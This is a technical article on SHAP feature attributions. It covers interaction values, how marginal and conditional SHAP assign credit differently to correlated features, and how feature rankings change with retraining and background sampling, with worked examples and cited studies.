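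The values for one prediction form a square matrix, with main effects on the diagonal and interactions elsewhere. Each row adds up to one feature's SHAP value, and the whole matrix adds up to the prediction minus the base value. For the last row of the table, the matrix total is 9 + 4 + 8 + 8 = 29.

In the mortality model, men have a higher predicted risk than women at every age, so their points are on the right in the summary plot's row for sex. The interaction values for age and sex show that this difference changes over a lifetime and is largest at about 60, which the summary plot could not show. Lundberg and colleagues consider deaths from heart disease among men near that age a plausible cause. In the kidney model, a high white blood cell count raised the predicted risk more when blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that the kidneys normally remove, was also high.

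Interaction values take more computation than SHAP values. The path-dependent algorithm runs twice for each feature, once treating it as known and once as unknown, so the time grows in proportion to the number of features (79 in the mortality model). This is still manageable for trees, but Lundberg and colleagues estimated that a sampling method would have needed more than three years of processor time for the kidney data.

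Interaction values also depend on the value function. The model 10A + 10B contains no interaction, and marginal SHAP correctly gives an interaction value of zero, but the path-dependent version gives each feature an interaction share of -1.5 for a person with both features.

A matrix for every prediction is hard to display, so the shap library draws a grid of small summary plots, one for each pair of features, and shows seven features by default. Both shap and shapviz double the values off the diagonal so that each panel shows the whole interaction. The person with A = 1 and B = 1, whose matrix has two entries of 8 for age and blood pressure, would therefore have a dot at 16 in the panel for that pair. shapiq instead puts interactions into an ordinary summary plot, with one strip of dots for each feature involved in an interaction. The dots have the same horizontal positions in each strip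 but different colours, so readers can see which combinations of high and low values raise the prediction.

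## Correlated features: how credit moves between them

A summary plot gives each feature its own row, but the features are often correlated. Heavier people tend to have larger waists, for example, and wide particle jets tend to contain many particles. When features are correlated, marginal and conditional SHAP can give very different values for the same fitted model, even if both are computed exactly.

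### A feature the model ignores

The simplest useful example is a model that takes two features, x₁ and x₂, but outputs f = x₁ and ignores x₂. Both features follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and their correlation is r.

The Shapley formula uses the model's output for four sets of known features. With nothing known, the output is the average of x₁, which is 0. If x₁ is known, the output is x₁, whether or not x₂ is also known. Marginal and conditional SHAP differ only when x₂ is known and x₁ is not. Marginal SHAP then draws x₁ from its overall distribution, so the average is again 0. Conditional SHAP draws x₁ from cases with the same x₂, and for standard normal features the average of x₁ among those cases is r·x₂.

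| Features known | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | x₁ | x₁ |
| x₂ | 0 | r·x₂ |
| x₁ and x₂ | x₁ | x₁ |

Each SHAP value averages what the feature adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second. The marginal values are

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\,[(x_1-0)+(x_1-0)]=x_1$$

$$\phi_2=\tfrac12\,[(0-0)+(x_1-x_1)]=0$$

and the conditional values are

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\,[(x_1-0)+(x_1-r x_2)]=x_1-\tfrac{r x_2}{2}$$

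$$\phi_2=\tfrac12\,[(r x_2-0)+(x_1-x_1)]=\tfrac{r x_2}{2}$$

With r = 0.8 and the input (1, 1), marginal SHAP gives 1 and 0, while conditional SHAP gives 0.6 and 0.4. Both pairs add up to the output of 1.

In a summary plot of the conditional SHAP values, the dots for x₂ run smoothly from blue on the left to red on the right, as they would for a feature that the model uses. The mean absolute SHAP value is 0.32 for x₂ and 0.58 for x₁, so x₂ looks more than half as important as x₁, even though only x₁ affects the model's output.

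The same steps work for any linear model of two standard normal features, f = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂. Compared with marginal SHAP, conditional SHAP moves the amount

$$t=\tfrac{r}{2}\,(b_1x_2-b_2x_1)$$

from x₁ to x₂. Chen and colleagues simulated a case of this kind with the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ and the input (1, 1, 1). If only x₂ and x₃ are correlated, with r = 0.8, their conditional values are 2.4 and 2.6 instead of 2 and 3. As the correlation approaches 1, both approach 2.5.

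Credit shifts more when the coefficients have opposite signs. For f = x₁ - x₂ and the input (1, 1), the marginal values are 1 and -1, while the conditional values at r = 0.8 are 0.2 and -0.2. A marginal summary plot can therefore show two features with wide strips in opposite directions, even though their effects mostly cancel in real cases.

### Inputs that no case has

Marginal SHAP gives x₂ no credit because it ignores the correlation between the features, which also creates unrealistic inputs. At a correlation of 0.8, x₁ and x₂ differ by more than 2 in about one real case in 640. They differ by that much in about one in six of the inputs that marginal SHAP creates by combining x₁ from one case with x₂ from another.

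The training data contain few or no such rows, so they do little to constrain the model's output there. In an extreme example, two features are always equal, with half of all cases at (0, 0) and half at (1, 1). The four models below give the same output for every real case. The last two columns give the SHAP values of x₁ and x₂ for the case (1, 1).

| Model | Output for (0, 0) | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) | Marginal | Conditional |
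|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| x₁ + 10x₁(1 - x₂) | 0 | 1 | 11 | 0 | 3 and -2.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

The last model predicts only 0 or 1 for real cases, but its marginal SHAP values are 3 and -2.5 because they depend on its output of 11 for an input that never occurs. Conditional SHAP avoids that input, but it gives the same values for all four models, so an analyst cannot use it to determine which of the two features a model uses.

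Unusual feature combinations can distort a ReLU network's marginal SHAP values more than a random forest's. The forest's output always stays within the range of the numbers stored in its leaves, while the network's output can keep growing far beyond anything it produces for real cases.

### A reversed sign in particle physics

*The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers* (Vent, Winterhalder and Plehn, 2026) reports a summary plot that seemed to contradict the physics. In high-energy particle collisions, quarks and gluons produce jets, which are narrow sprays of other particles. Gluon jets usually contain more particles and are wider than quark jets. Vent and colleagues trained a neural network to tell simulated quark jets from simulated gluon jets using four measurements, including the number of particles and the jet's width. Positive SHAP values moved the prediction towards "quark".

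A narrow jet should therefore have had a positive SHAP value for width, but narrow jets had negative values in the plot. Vent and colleagues say the classifier was working correctly. Narrow jets include quark jets with few particles and some gluon jets with many, and the network had learned that a narrow jet with many particles is typical of gluons. They attribute the negative values to marginal SHAP, which varies the number of particles as if it were independent of the width.

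A reversed sign can also describe a model accurately. Suppose a linear model computes a quark score of -n + 0.3w, where n is the number of particles and w is the width, both in standard deviations from their means, with a correlation of 0.8. Narrow jets have higher quark scores on average because they usually contain few particles. But among jets with the same number of particles, a narrower jet has a lower score. For a jet with n = -1 and w = -1, the marginal SHAP value of the width is -0.3, the coefficient of w times its value. The conditional value is 0.22. It is positive, as a physicist would expect, because it also includes what the width implies about the number of particles.

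Vent and colleagues solved the problem by replacing the width with a ratio of two related measurements that is much less correlated with the number of particles. The signs for the number of particles, this ratio and a measure of energy correlation then matched expectations. The classifier's AUC, the probability that it scores a random quark jet above a random gluon jet, also improved slightly, from 0.863 to 0.872.

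Other correlations remained. In another classifier with more correlated inputs, the energy measure's direction reversed and it swapped places with the particle count in the ranking. Only a set of three nearly uncorrelated inputs, with an AUC of 0.865, gave a plot that agreed with the researchers' separate analysis of a larger network.

Each new set of inputs requires a new model, so the final plot doesn't correct the explanation of the original model. Changing inputs until a plot looks right is also risky. In quark-gluon physics, physicists can use decades of theory to predict what the plot should look like, but in a field without such theory, an analyst could remove a real and surprising effect.

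### The case for marginal SHAP

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that marginal SHAP is the right definition, not just a convenient approximation. They distinguish a person's actual features from the numbers entered into the model. To find out what an input does, we can set it to a chosen value, leave the other inputs as they would otherwise be, and average the model's output over them. The result is exactly the marginal value function. We don't need to know how age affects blood pressure in real people, because the only causes in question are the model's inputs and the only effect is its output.

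Janzing and colleagues also tested their argument on linear models. In one experiment, they repeatedly picked four of the 561 features in a dataset of smartphone motion measurements and trained a linear model to predict one from the other three. They then compared both kinds of SHAP value with each coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. Over 1,000 runs, the marginal values were closer. But that product is the formula for marginal SHAP values in a linear model, so the experiment measures how far the two kinds differ and can't show which is right.

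*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) reaches a similar position by listing problems with conditional SHAP. A linear model trained on data from 442 diabetes patients used only three of the ten features, but the other seven also received non-zero conditional values.

Conditional values can even reverse the direction of an effect. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a model with the output 100x + y and three equally common kinds of case:

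| x | y | Model output | Marginal SHAP value of y | Conditional SHAP value of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 101 | 0.33 | -7.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | -0.67 | 16.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | -8.2 |

In these data, y is 0 only when x is 1, so learning that y is 0 reveals that x adds 100 points, and y gets part of the credit. A summary plot of the conditional values would have y's blue dot on the right and its red dots on the left, even though the model's output rises with y.

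Computing conditional averages directly from matching rows can cause another problem. If none of a person's exact values occurs in any other row, the first feature revealed always identifies the person and is credited with the whole gap between the prediction and the base value. Every feature comes first equally often, so all of them get the same SHAP value, regardless of the model. With continuous data, a tiny amount of random noise is enough to cause this. Sundararajan and Najmi tried averaging over similar rows instead, but the results depended on how similar the rows had to be. This problem comes from how the conditional values are estimated, whereas unused features can still receive credit even with perfect estimates.

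They also report that conditional SHAP can violate linearity, which would be a serious problem for tree ensembles. But their example, which adds a function of y alone to a function of x alone, explains each function using only its own feature. If both features are included in every calculation, the conditional values do add up. The example shows that conditional values depend on which features are included in the explanation, even if the model ignores some of them. Conditional SHAP therefore loses a shortcut that makes marginal SHAP fast for trees. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* points out that a feature that a tree never tests gets zero from that tree under marginal SHAP, but not necessarily under conditional SHAP.

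### The case for conditional SHAP

In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) want v(S) to be the best estimate of the model's output for someone who knows only the features in S. The estimate with the smallest squared error is the conditional expectation. In the first example, a person who knows that x₂ is 1 should expect an output of 0.8. Marginal SHAP gives 0, which ignores available information.

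On this view, assuming that features are independent is an error, and Aas and colleagues warn that the resulting explanations can be "very wrong" even for a linear model. They measure accuracy against the conditional value itself, which favours conditional SHAP, just as the benchmark of Janzing and colleagues favours marginal SHAP.

As Chen and colleagues note, Frye, Feige and Rowat raised the objection about unrealistic inputs in 2019. Sundararajan and Najmi accept part of the objection. They prefer to compare a case with a single reference row, but acknowledge that this method is also likely to construct unrealistic inputs.

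The two sides also interpret the same result differently. Suppose a bank leaves a sensitive feature out of its model, but conditional SHAP still gives that feature credit. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model uses the feature. Chen and colleagues see a possible benefit, because the credit may reveal that the model depends on the feature indirectly, through correlated features. The credit shows that the sensitive feature helps predict the model's output, but not that the model receives it as an input. Chen and colleagues note that a simple correlation analysis can also find these correlated features.

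### Choosing by purpose

Chen and colleagues conclude that neither version is right in general. They recommend marginal SHAP for explaining a particular model ("true to the model") and conditional SHAP for learning about relationships in the data ("true to the data"). They support this with three experiments, all on linear models. For conditional SHAP, they assume the features follow a multivariate normal distribution.

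The first experiment used US health survey data on 25,535 people to predict death within five years. The model used age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Marginal SHAP assigned body mass index zero credit. When the conditional calculation included it, it received clear credit, and the other features became relatively less important. A reader of the conditional summary plot could easily conclude that the model uses body mass index.

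In the second experiment, they trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, an online lender, to predict whether borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and then replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their average values. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one.

This result follows almost directly from the formulas. Logistic regression is linear in log-odds, so a feature's marginal SHAP value is exactly how much the prediction falls when that feature moves to its average, and no other ranking could do better. The experiment does show that the advantage is large in real data. But it only changes the model's inputs, while a real applicant who raises their income may change several other features too.

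The third experiment is a fairer comparison because neither version defines the correct answer. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of gene activity, covering 1,000 genes, from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They chose 40 of the genes at random and simulated a drug response by summing their activity and adding random noise. They trained a Lasso model, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero. When several genes carry similar information, Lasso tends to keep one and drop the others, and it may keep the wrong one.

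They ranked the genes by mean absolute SHAP and counted how many of the 40 true genes appeared by each position in the list. Both versions did better than chance, and conditional SHAP found more of the true genes at every position. It gave credit to genes that Lasso had dropped but that were correlated with genes Lasso had kept.

Elastic Net is a linear regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated features. Marginal SHAP found more true genes with Elastic Net than with Lasso, and Chen and colleagues describe Elastic Net with marginal SHAP as about as effective as Lasso with conditional SHAP. Preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop, while fitting Elastic Net took seconds. The simulated response was a simple sum of gene activities, which suits linear models, so the experiment doesn't show that either approach would find the right genes when effects are curved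 or interact.

Most summary plots are meant to show what a trained model does with its inputs, and marginal SHAP is the better choice for that purpose. Sarpong and Commey say the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based explanations, so the caption should name it. Naming it is especially important for tree models, because path-dependent TreeSHAP gives a third set of values that generally matches neither marginal nor conditional SHAP.

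### Estimating conditional SHAP

Aas and colleagues built the R package shapr to estimate conditional SHAP values. There are several approaches:

- **A normal distribution.** The analyst estimates the features' means and covariances, and a standard formula then gives the distribution of the hidden features. In the example with two features, the formula reduces to the average r·x₂. It works well if the data are close to normal.
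- **Similar rows.** The method measures how close each training row is to the case on the known features, gives closer rows more weight, and averages the model's outputs. The analyst must choose how quickly the weights fall with distance.
- **A generative model.** A neural network or a set of trees learns the distribution of the hidden features and produces realistic values for them.
- **Regression.** The conditional output is the best prediction of f(x) from the known features, so the analyst can train a second model to make that prediction. The most accurate variants train a separate model for every set of features.

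*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) compared these approaches and also tested TabPFN, a neural network trained on more than 100 million artificial datasets. TabPFN can make predictions from a new table without further training, which makes it practical to use a separate regression for every set of features.

For real data, the true conditional values are unknown, so Olsen and Christensen measured the average squared difference between the model's output for the complete row and the estimated v(S). Lower scores are better, but the score can't reach zero because the hidden features leave some uncertainty about the output. The scales differ between columns, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

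| Method | Abalone | Diabetes | Wine | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between features | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Model explained | smooth regression | linear regression | random forest | CatBoost |
| Assuming independence | 8.679 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| Generative neural network | 1.182 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| Separate regressions, random forest | 1.239 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.027 |
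| Separate regressions, TabPFN | 1.135 | 0.125 | 0.144 | 0.029 |

The marginal method, which assumes independence, has more than seven times the error of any other method in the table on the strongly correlated abalone data. Marginal values are therefore a very poor substitute for conditional ones in such data. The table doesn't show that marginal SHAP describes the model badly, because the conditional expectation has the lowest possible score by definition.

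No estimator was best everywhere. TabPFN had the lowest error for smooth models, but for the random forest trained on the wine data it was hardly better than assuming the features were independent, and regressions that used a random forest had half TabPFN's error. Olsen and Christensen confirm earlier advice to choose an estimator that resembles the model being explained. In their simulations, methods based on a normal distribution did best when the data were normal and much worse when they were not.

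Computing time rises quickly with the number of features. The Adult data have 14 features and therefore 16,384 sets of features, and the version of TabPFN in the table took three days on a graphics processor to explain the predictions for 162 people. Marginal SHAP takes seconds for a tree ensemble of ordinary size.

Estimates also come with uncertainty that a summary plot doesn't show. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that shapr does not provide confidence intervals with established coverage, and develops them for a conditional measure of overall importance. In a test on diabetes data, *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) found that repeated conditional estimates sometimes disagreed about a patient's most important feature, though less often than repeated marginal KernelSHAP estimates did. The two methods ran with different settings,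 so the difference may not come from the value function.

Estimation is unnecessary if the analyst already knows how one feature determines another, as when an age group is calculated from age. *RelShap* (2026) works through a linear model in which x₁ determines x₂. If x₁ is known, the method calculates x₂ from it, and if only x₂ is known, it draws x₁ from its overall distribution, as marginal SHAP does. As a result, half of the marginal SHAP value of x₂ moves to x₁. The method prevents impossible combinations when x₁ is known, but when only x₂ is known, it could still assign an age of 25 to a person in the group "60 to 69".

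### Grouping features

Another option is to group correlated features and give each group a single SHAP value, without dividing the credit among its features. Each group is treated as one player, whose features are either all known or all hidden. If the groups are independent of one another, each group's value is the same under marginal and conditional SHAP. In the first example, the group containing x₁ and x₂ gets 1 for the input (1, 1) under either version.

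Grouping also keeps duplicates from changing the credit that other features get. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features, x₁ and x₃, each of which is equally often -1 and 1. When both are 1, the output is 1 and each feature gets half of it. Then someone adds x₂, an exact copy of x₁, to the table.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ (copy of x₁) | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP, if the model uses only x₁ | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
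| Conditional SHAP | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Conditional SHAP with x₁ and x₂ as one group | 1/2 for the group | | 1/2 |
| Conditional Owen values | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

With conditional SHAP, the copy raises the value of x₃ from 1/2 to 2/3, even though the copy adds no information. This happens because x₃ completes the product whenever it comes after at least one of the copies, which it does in two thirds of all orders. Treating the copies as a group restores the even split.

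Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for grouped features, also give each feature in a group its own share. They average only over orders in which the group's features appear consecutively, so the features' values always add up to the group's value. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* describes grouping features by a measure of dependence, then computing either Owen values or values for whole groups, as a way to reduce the difference between the marginal and conditional versions. Within each group, the features' shares still depend on which version the analyst uses.

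Aas and colleagues proposed the simpler step of calculating ordinary SHAP values first and then adding together those of dependent features. As with one-hot columns, the sum generally differs from the value the group would get as a single player. In the example, the conditional values of x₁ and x₂ add up to 1/3, whereas the group's value is 1/2.

Grouping correlated features makes a plot shorter and more stable, but less detailed. A plot with one row for "blood pressure" can't show whether the model relies on the systolic or the diastolic reading. Colour has no clear meaning for a group, as in the summary plot's combined last row. The analyst also has to decide how strongly features must be correlated to be grouped, and that decision can change the ranking.

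If the analyst supplies a clustering of the features, the shap library's bar plot places redundant features next to each other and connects them with brackets. The brackets show that two bars may represent much the same information. This grouping doesn't change the SHAP values, so it can't correct a misleading sign or remove the influence of unrealistic inputs. The summary plot has no such brackets, so an analyst may want to show both charts.

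### Removing correlated features before training

The most direct remedy is to train the model without redundant features. Schwartz, Wang and Fang tested this on LendingClub data in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025). They observed that SHAP sometimes gives two highly correlated features values of opposite sign, as in the model x₁ - x₂ above, and that this makes a list of top features hard to trust.

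They took the 25 features with the highest SHAP ranking and looked for highly correlated pairs. From each pair, they removed the lower-ranked feature unless it was in the top ten, stopping when 20 features remained. They then compared models trained on these 20 features with models trained on the original top 20, using both XGBoost and the Explainable Boosting Machine, which adds up a separate curve for each feature.

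| Model | AUC, original top 20 | AUC after removing correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.6641 | 0.6658 |
| Explainable Boosting Machine | 0.6720 | 0.6725 |

The gains are too small to show that removal improves predictions, but they suggest that it did no harm. However, Schwartz and colleagues report that removing a top-ten feature often made the model worse, so they kept all ten even when some were highly correlated. SHAP can therefore still split credit between correlated features at the top of their plots, where readers look first.

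Using SHAP to decide which features to remove can also mislead, because if a model splits its reliance between two near-copies of an important feature, each may get only half the credit and both may rank too low to be listed. It is safer to look for duplicates in the data before computing SHAP values. Subject knowledge can then guide the choice of which one to keep, such as the cheaper or more reliable measurement. The remaining feature will get the credit for everything it shares with the dropped one, so the caption or text should mention the dropped feature.

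## How much the plot changes with retraining and sampling

If two features are always equal, training could produce a model that uses only the first or one that uses only the second. Nothing in the data favours either model, but marginal SHAP ranks the features in opposite orders for the two. A SHAP ranking can therefore be correct for one model and wrong for another trained on the same data.

Strong correlation between two features is enough to make their order in the plot change with retraining. The Breast Cancer Wisconsin data contain 30 measurements of cell nuclei from 569 tumour samples, and two of them, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", have a correlation of 0.98. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, trained 50 XGBoost models on these data with different random seeds and ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP value. The flip rate, which measures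 how often retraining reverses the order of two features, was 48% for this pair, close to the 50% expected if the order were random.

### The impossibility proof

Caraker and colleagues proved that no ranking can have all three of these properties when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the model gives the first more importance.
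- A ranking is stable if it stays the same for every model that training could produce.
- A ranking is complete if it decides the order of every pair, with no ties. This is unrelated to additivity, which some authors also call completeness.

The proof needs one premise, the Rashomon property, which here means that some of the models that training could produce give perimeter more importance than area and others do the reverse. Suppose a ranking had all three properties. Because it is complete, it must put one of the two features first, say perimeter. Because it is stable, it must do so for every model. But some model gives area more importance, and to be faithful to that model the ranking must put area first, which is a contradiction.

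The proof relies mainly on its premise, and the argument for that premise assumes that swapping the perimeter and area columns would leave the distribution of the data unchanged. Under this assumption, if a model relies more on perimeter, swapping its two inputs gives an equally accurate model with the two importances swapped. A training method with no built-in preference for either column is then equally likely to produce either order of importance.

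Real features are rarely interchangeable. The ranking of two correlated features is unstable only if they also have similar importance. In the breast cancer data, mean area and mean concave points have a correlation of 0.82, but their flip rate is only 2% because one is clearly more important. In a set of Lending Club loans, Caraker and colleagues found three correlated pairs, one with a correlation of 0.86, and none was unstable.

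Conditional SHAP narrows the gap between two correlated features, but the one the model uses still ranks higher, so the order flips if a retrained model uses the other.

### Boosted trees, forests and neural networks

In boosted trees, the feature that training happens to choose first can gain a lasting advantage. For example, once a tree has split on perimeter, later trees fit the remaining error, so area can mainly add information that perimeter lacks.

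Caraker and colleagues turn this into a formula with two assumptions, which they state as axioms. One is that, out of T splits, the first feature gets T/(2 - r²) and the other gets (1 - r²)T/(2 - r²), where r is their correlation. With 100 splits and r = 0.9, that is 84 and 16. The other assumption is that a feature's importance is proportional to its number of splits. The ratio of the two importances is then

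$$\frac{\phi_{\text{first}}}{\phi_{\text{other}}}=\frac{1}{1-r^2}$$

which is 5.3 at r = 0.9 and grows without limit as r approaches 1.

The researchers checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies each logical step. The impossibility result assumes only the Rashomon property. The ratio also depends on the axioms, and Lean cannot check whether XGBoost satisfies them. To test the formula, the researchers counted splits in XGBoost models with 100 trees, trained on simulated data with two groups of five correlated features.

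| Correlation | Formula | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 6 | Depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 1.28 | 1.19 | 1.65 | 2.23 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.26 | 1.67 | 2.25 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 1.42 | 1.24 | 1.74 | 2.28 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.30 | 1.90 | 2.49 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.16 | 1.32 | 2.03 | 2.62 |

The formula matches the measured ratios poorly. At r = 0.9 the measured ratio is between 1.3 and 2.5, and for trees of depth 3 it hardly depends on the correlation. The formula is not an upper bound, since every measured ratio at r = 0.3 exceeds it. Replacing r² with about 0.6r² gives a good fit for trees of depth 1, because a single split captures only part of a feature's signal, but no such correction works at depth 10. The proportionality assumption is also rough. On the breast cancer data, SHAP importance per split varied between features by about 35% at depth 1 and 66% at depth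 6. Caraker and colleagues call the formula an order-of-magnitude prediction.

A companion paper, *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), tests the mechanism more directly. It measures stability as the average rank correlation between repeated runs, where 1 means identical rankings. When the features had a correlation of 0.9, a single XGBoost model with about 15,000 trees scored 0.938, while an average over independently trained models with the same total number of trees scored 0.977. The single model was also less stable when the features were uncorrelated (0.955 against 0.973), and it predicted less accurately, so the advantage of the first feature explains only part of the difference.

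Random forests train their trees independently, so an early choice in one tree does not influence the next. Caraker and colleagues argue informally that the importance ratio approaches 1 as the forest grows, with the deviation shrinking with the square root of the number of trees. They did not measure this ratio, but in the companion paper, forests gave much more stable rankings on the breast cancer data than single tuned XGBoost models (0.922 against 0.376). A forest can still rank either of two equal features first, but it should do so by a small margin, which is visible in a bar chart but not in a list of ranks.

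There is no formula for neural networks, because the result depends on the architecture and the random starting weights. In the experiments, networks were less stable than boosted trees. Of the 435 feature pairs in the breast cancer data, 380 had a flip rate above 10% across 20 networks, compared with 162 across 50 XGBoost models.

These counts reflect changes in the data split as well as retraining, because each seed also had its own split into training and test data. When the researchers kept the split fixed for XGBoost, the number of unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102.

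### A survey of 77 datasets

Caraker and colleagues measured how common the problem is by training 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets, mostly from a standard benchmark collection. They counted a dataset as unstable if it had at least one pair of features, with an absolute correlation above 0.5, whose order in three or more of the 20 models differed from the majority's.

By this criterion, 52 datasets, or 68%, were unstable (95% confidence interval 56% to 77%). The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among those with 20 or more.

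The paper calls 68% a conservative lower bound because a survey of 20 models often misses an unstable pair. If the true chance of the less common order is 10%, the survey detects the pair only 32% of the time. At 15%, it detects the pair about 60% of the time.

But this is the power for one pair, and a dataset counts as unstable if any of its pairs crosses the threshold. A fairly stable pair, with a 5% true chance of swapping, still has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold by luck. In a dataset with 20 such pairs, the chance that at least one crosses it would be 79% if the pairs were independent. The criterion also treats a swap between the two least important features the same as a swap at the top. The survey therefore shows that some instability is common in benchmark data, but the share of datasets with a misleading top five could be much lower than 68%.

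A change in which feature ranks first can change the main reason given for a decision. In a simulated lending system with five correlated income features, Caraker and colleagues compared the explanations of 25 models for 6,602 rejected applicants. For 43% of the applicants, the main reason for rejection depended on which model was used.

### Averaging over retrained models

The proposed remedy, called DASH, is to average each feature's importance over about 25 independently trained models and report a tie where the average difference is too small to trust. For two features, let D̄ be the average difference in importance over M models and s the standard deviation of that difference. The test statistic is

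$$Z=\frac{|\bar D|}{s/\sqrt{M}}$$

and a value below 1.96 means a tie. For worst perimeter and worst area, the average difference is about 0.15 standard deviations. With 25 models, Z is about 0.15 × 5 = 0.75, so the two features share a rank.

A Z value above 1.96 makes the order of the averages credible, but the next model may still reverse it. The paper suggests that such pairs have flip rates of about 2.5% or less, but this does not follow from its formula. With 25 models, Z = 1.96 means that the average difference is 0.39 standard deviations. If the differences are normally distributed, about 35% of single models would then show the opposite order.

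How much averaging over 25 models helps depends on the pair of features being compared. In one simulation, it brought the flip rate below 1%. In another, the rate was between 3% and 4%, compared with 16% to 19% for single models. For worst perimeter and worst area, it was still 30%. The paper reports 0% for this pair with 50 models, but only 50 models existed, so every average used the same models and gave the same result. According to the paper's formula, lowering this pair's flip rate to 5% would take about 120 models.

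The full DASH procedure in the companion paper trains 200 XGBoost models with varied settings, limits each tree to 10–50% of the features, discards models that predict poorly, and averages up to 30 of the remaining models that use the features in different ways. The table compares its stability with that of simpler approaches over 50 repeated runs on fixed data.

| Dataset | One tuned model | Average over 30 seeds | Full DASH |
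|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 0.376 | 0.862 | 0.925 |
| Superconductor | 0.840 | 0.924 | 0.964 |
| California Housing | 0.969 | 0.977 | 0.978 |

Averaging over runs that differ only in the seed gives most of the improvement and is much easier to do. On simulated linear data, the two kinds of averaging were equally stable.

Averaging loses the order of features within a tied group, and the result no longer explains one particular model. The companion paper averages the SHAP values for each case, so an analyst can draw an ordinary summary plot from the result. Because SHAP values are linear, that plot exactly explains a model that averages the outputs of all the retrained models, if they share the same background data. A bank that uses only one of those models still needs that model's own SHAP values to explain its decisions. Caraker and colleagues recommend showing those values with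 a warning about instability.

A ranking that is stable across model seeds could still change with a new sample of patients. Caraker and colleagues combined seven simulated datasets with seven model seeds and measured how much the dataset and the seed each contributed to the variation in feature importance. Averaging cut the variation due to the seed by 86%, but the variation due to the dataset by only 31%.

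### Background rows and sampling error

SHAP values can also change when the model stays the same. Marginal SHAP depends on a random sample of background rows, and approximate explainers such as KernelSHAP add their own sampling error. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* points out that many stability tests rerun the whole process without separating these sources of variation from retraining.

Error from sampling the background data is hard to see in a summary plot. In a linear model, a new background sample changes only the average from which a feature's SHAP values are measured, so all the dots in that feature's row shift by the same amount and their spread stays the same. With 100 background observations, the typical error in that average is a tenth of the feature's standard deviation.

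Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, measured this error for a neural network that predicted deaths among intensive-care patients. They kept the network fixed, drew 100 background samples of each size and explained the same 13,476 admissions with DeepSHAP. When the sample grew from 100 to 1,000 rows, the variance of the SHAP values fell by a factor of about 13 for the median feature. The expected factor is about 10, because the mean squared error is typically inversely proportional to the number of background rows.

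The table shows how much the feature ranking changed between pairs of runs. Each ranking was divided into quarters. For each quarter, the table gives the number of features that appeared there in both runs, divided by the number that appeared there in at least one.

| Background rows | Top quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Bottom quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
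| 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

Features in the middle of the ranking changed places most. The exact order within each quarter was much less stable, even with 1,000 rows. The study covers only one network and one dataset, so the numbers may differ for others.

Retraining can change the plot far more than either of these sources. Caraker and colleagues explained one fixed neural network 20 times with KernelSHAP, using a new background sample each time. With 50 background rows, 47 of the 435 feature pairs in the breast cancer data had a flip rate above 10%, and with 200 rows only 18 did. Across 20 retrained networks, 380 pairs had a flip rate above 10%. Worst perimeter and worst area never swapped order while the network was fixed, but their flip rate was 40% across the retrained networks.

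TreeSHAP adds no sampling error, and its path-dependent version always gives the same values for a given model, but this does not make them more accurate.

The choice of rows to explain usually matters less for the ranking. *$\phi$-Table* (2025) compared rankings from 50, 100 and 300 explained rows with a reference based on up to 600 and found them already stable at the small sizes. But rare effects need more rows, because a condition that affects 1% of patients will have about one dot in a plot of 100 patients.

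### Showing the uncertainty

A summary plot has no error bars, but an analyst can add a bar chart of mean absolute SHAP values that shows each feature's range across retrained models. Resampling the rows explained for a single model does not show this range. In simulations by Caraker and colleagues, resampling the rows left the flip rate between 16% and 19%, the same as with no resampling, because the model never changed.

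Another option is to rank two features only if their confidence intervals do not overlap. In the same simulations, this reduced the flip rate to between 0.2% and 3.1%, but it left almost half the pairs unranked.

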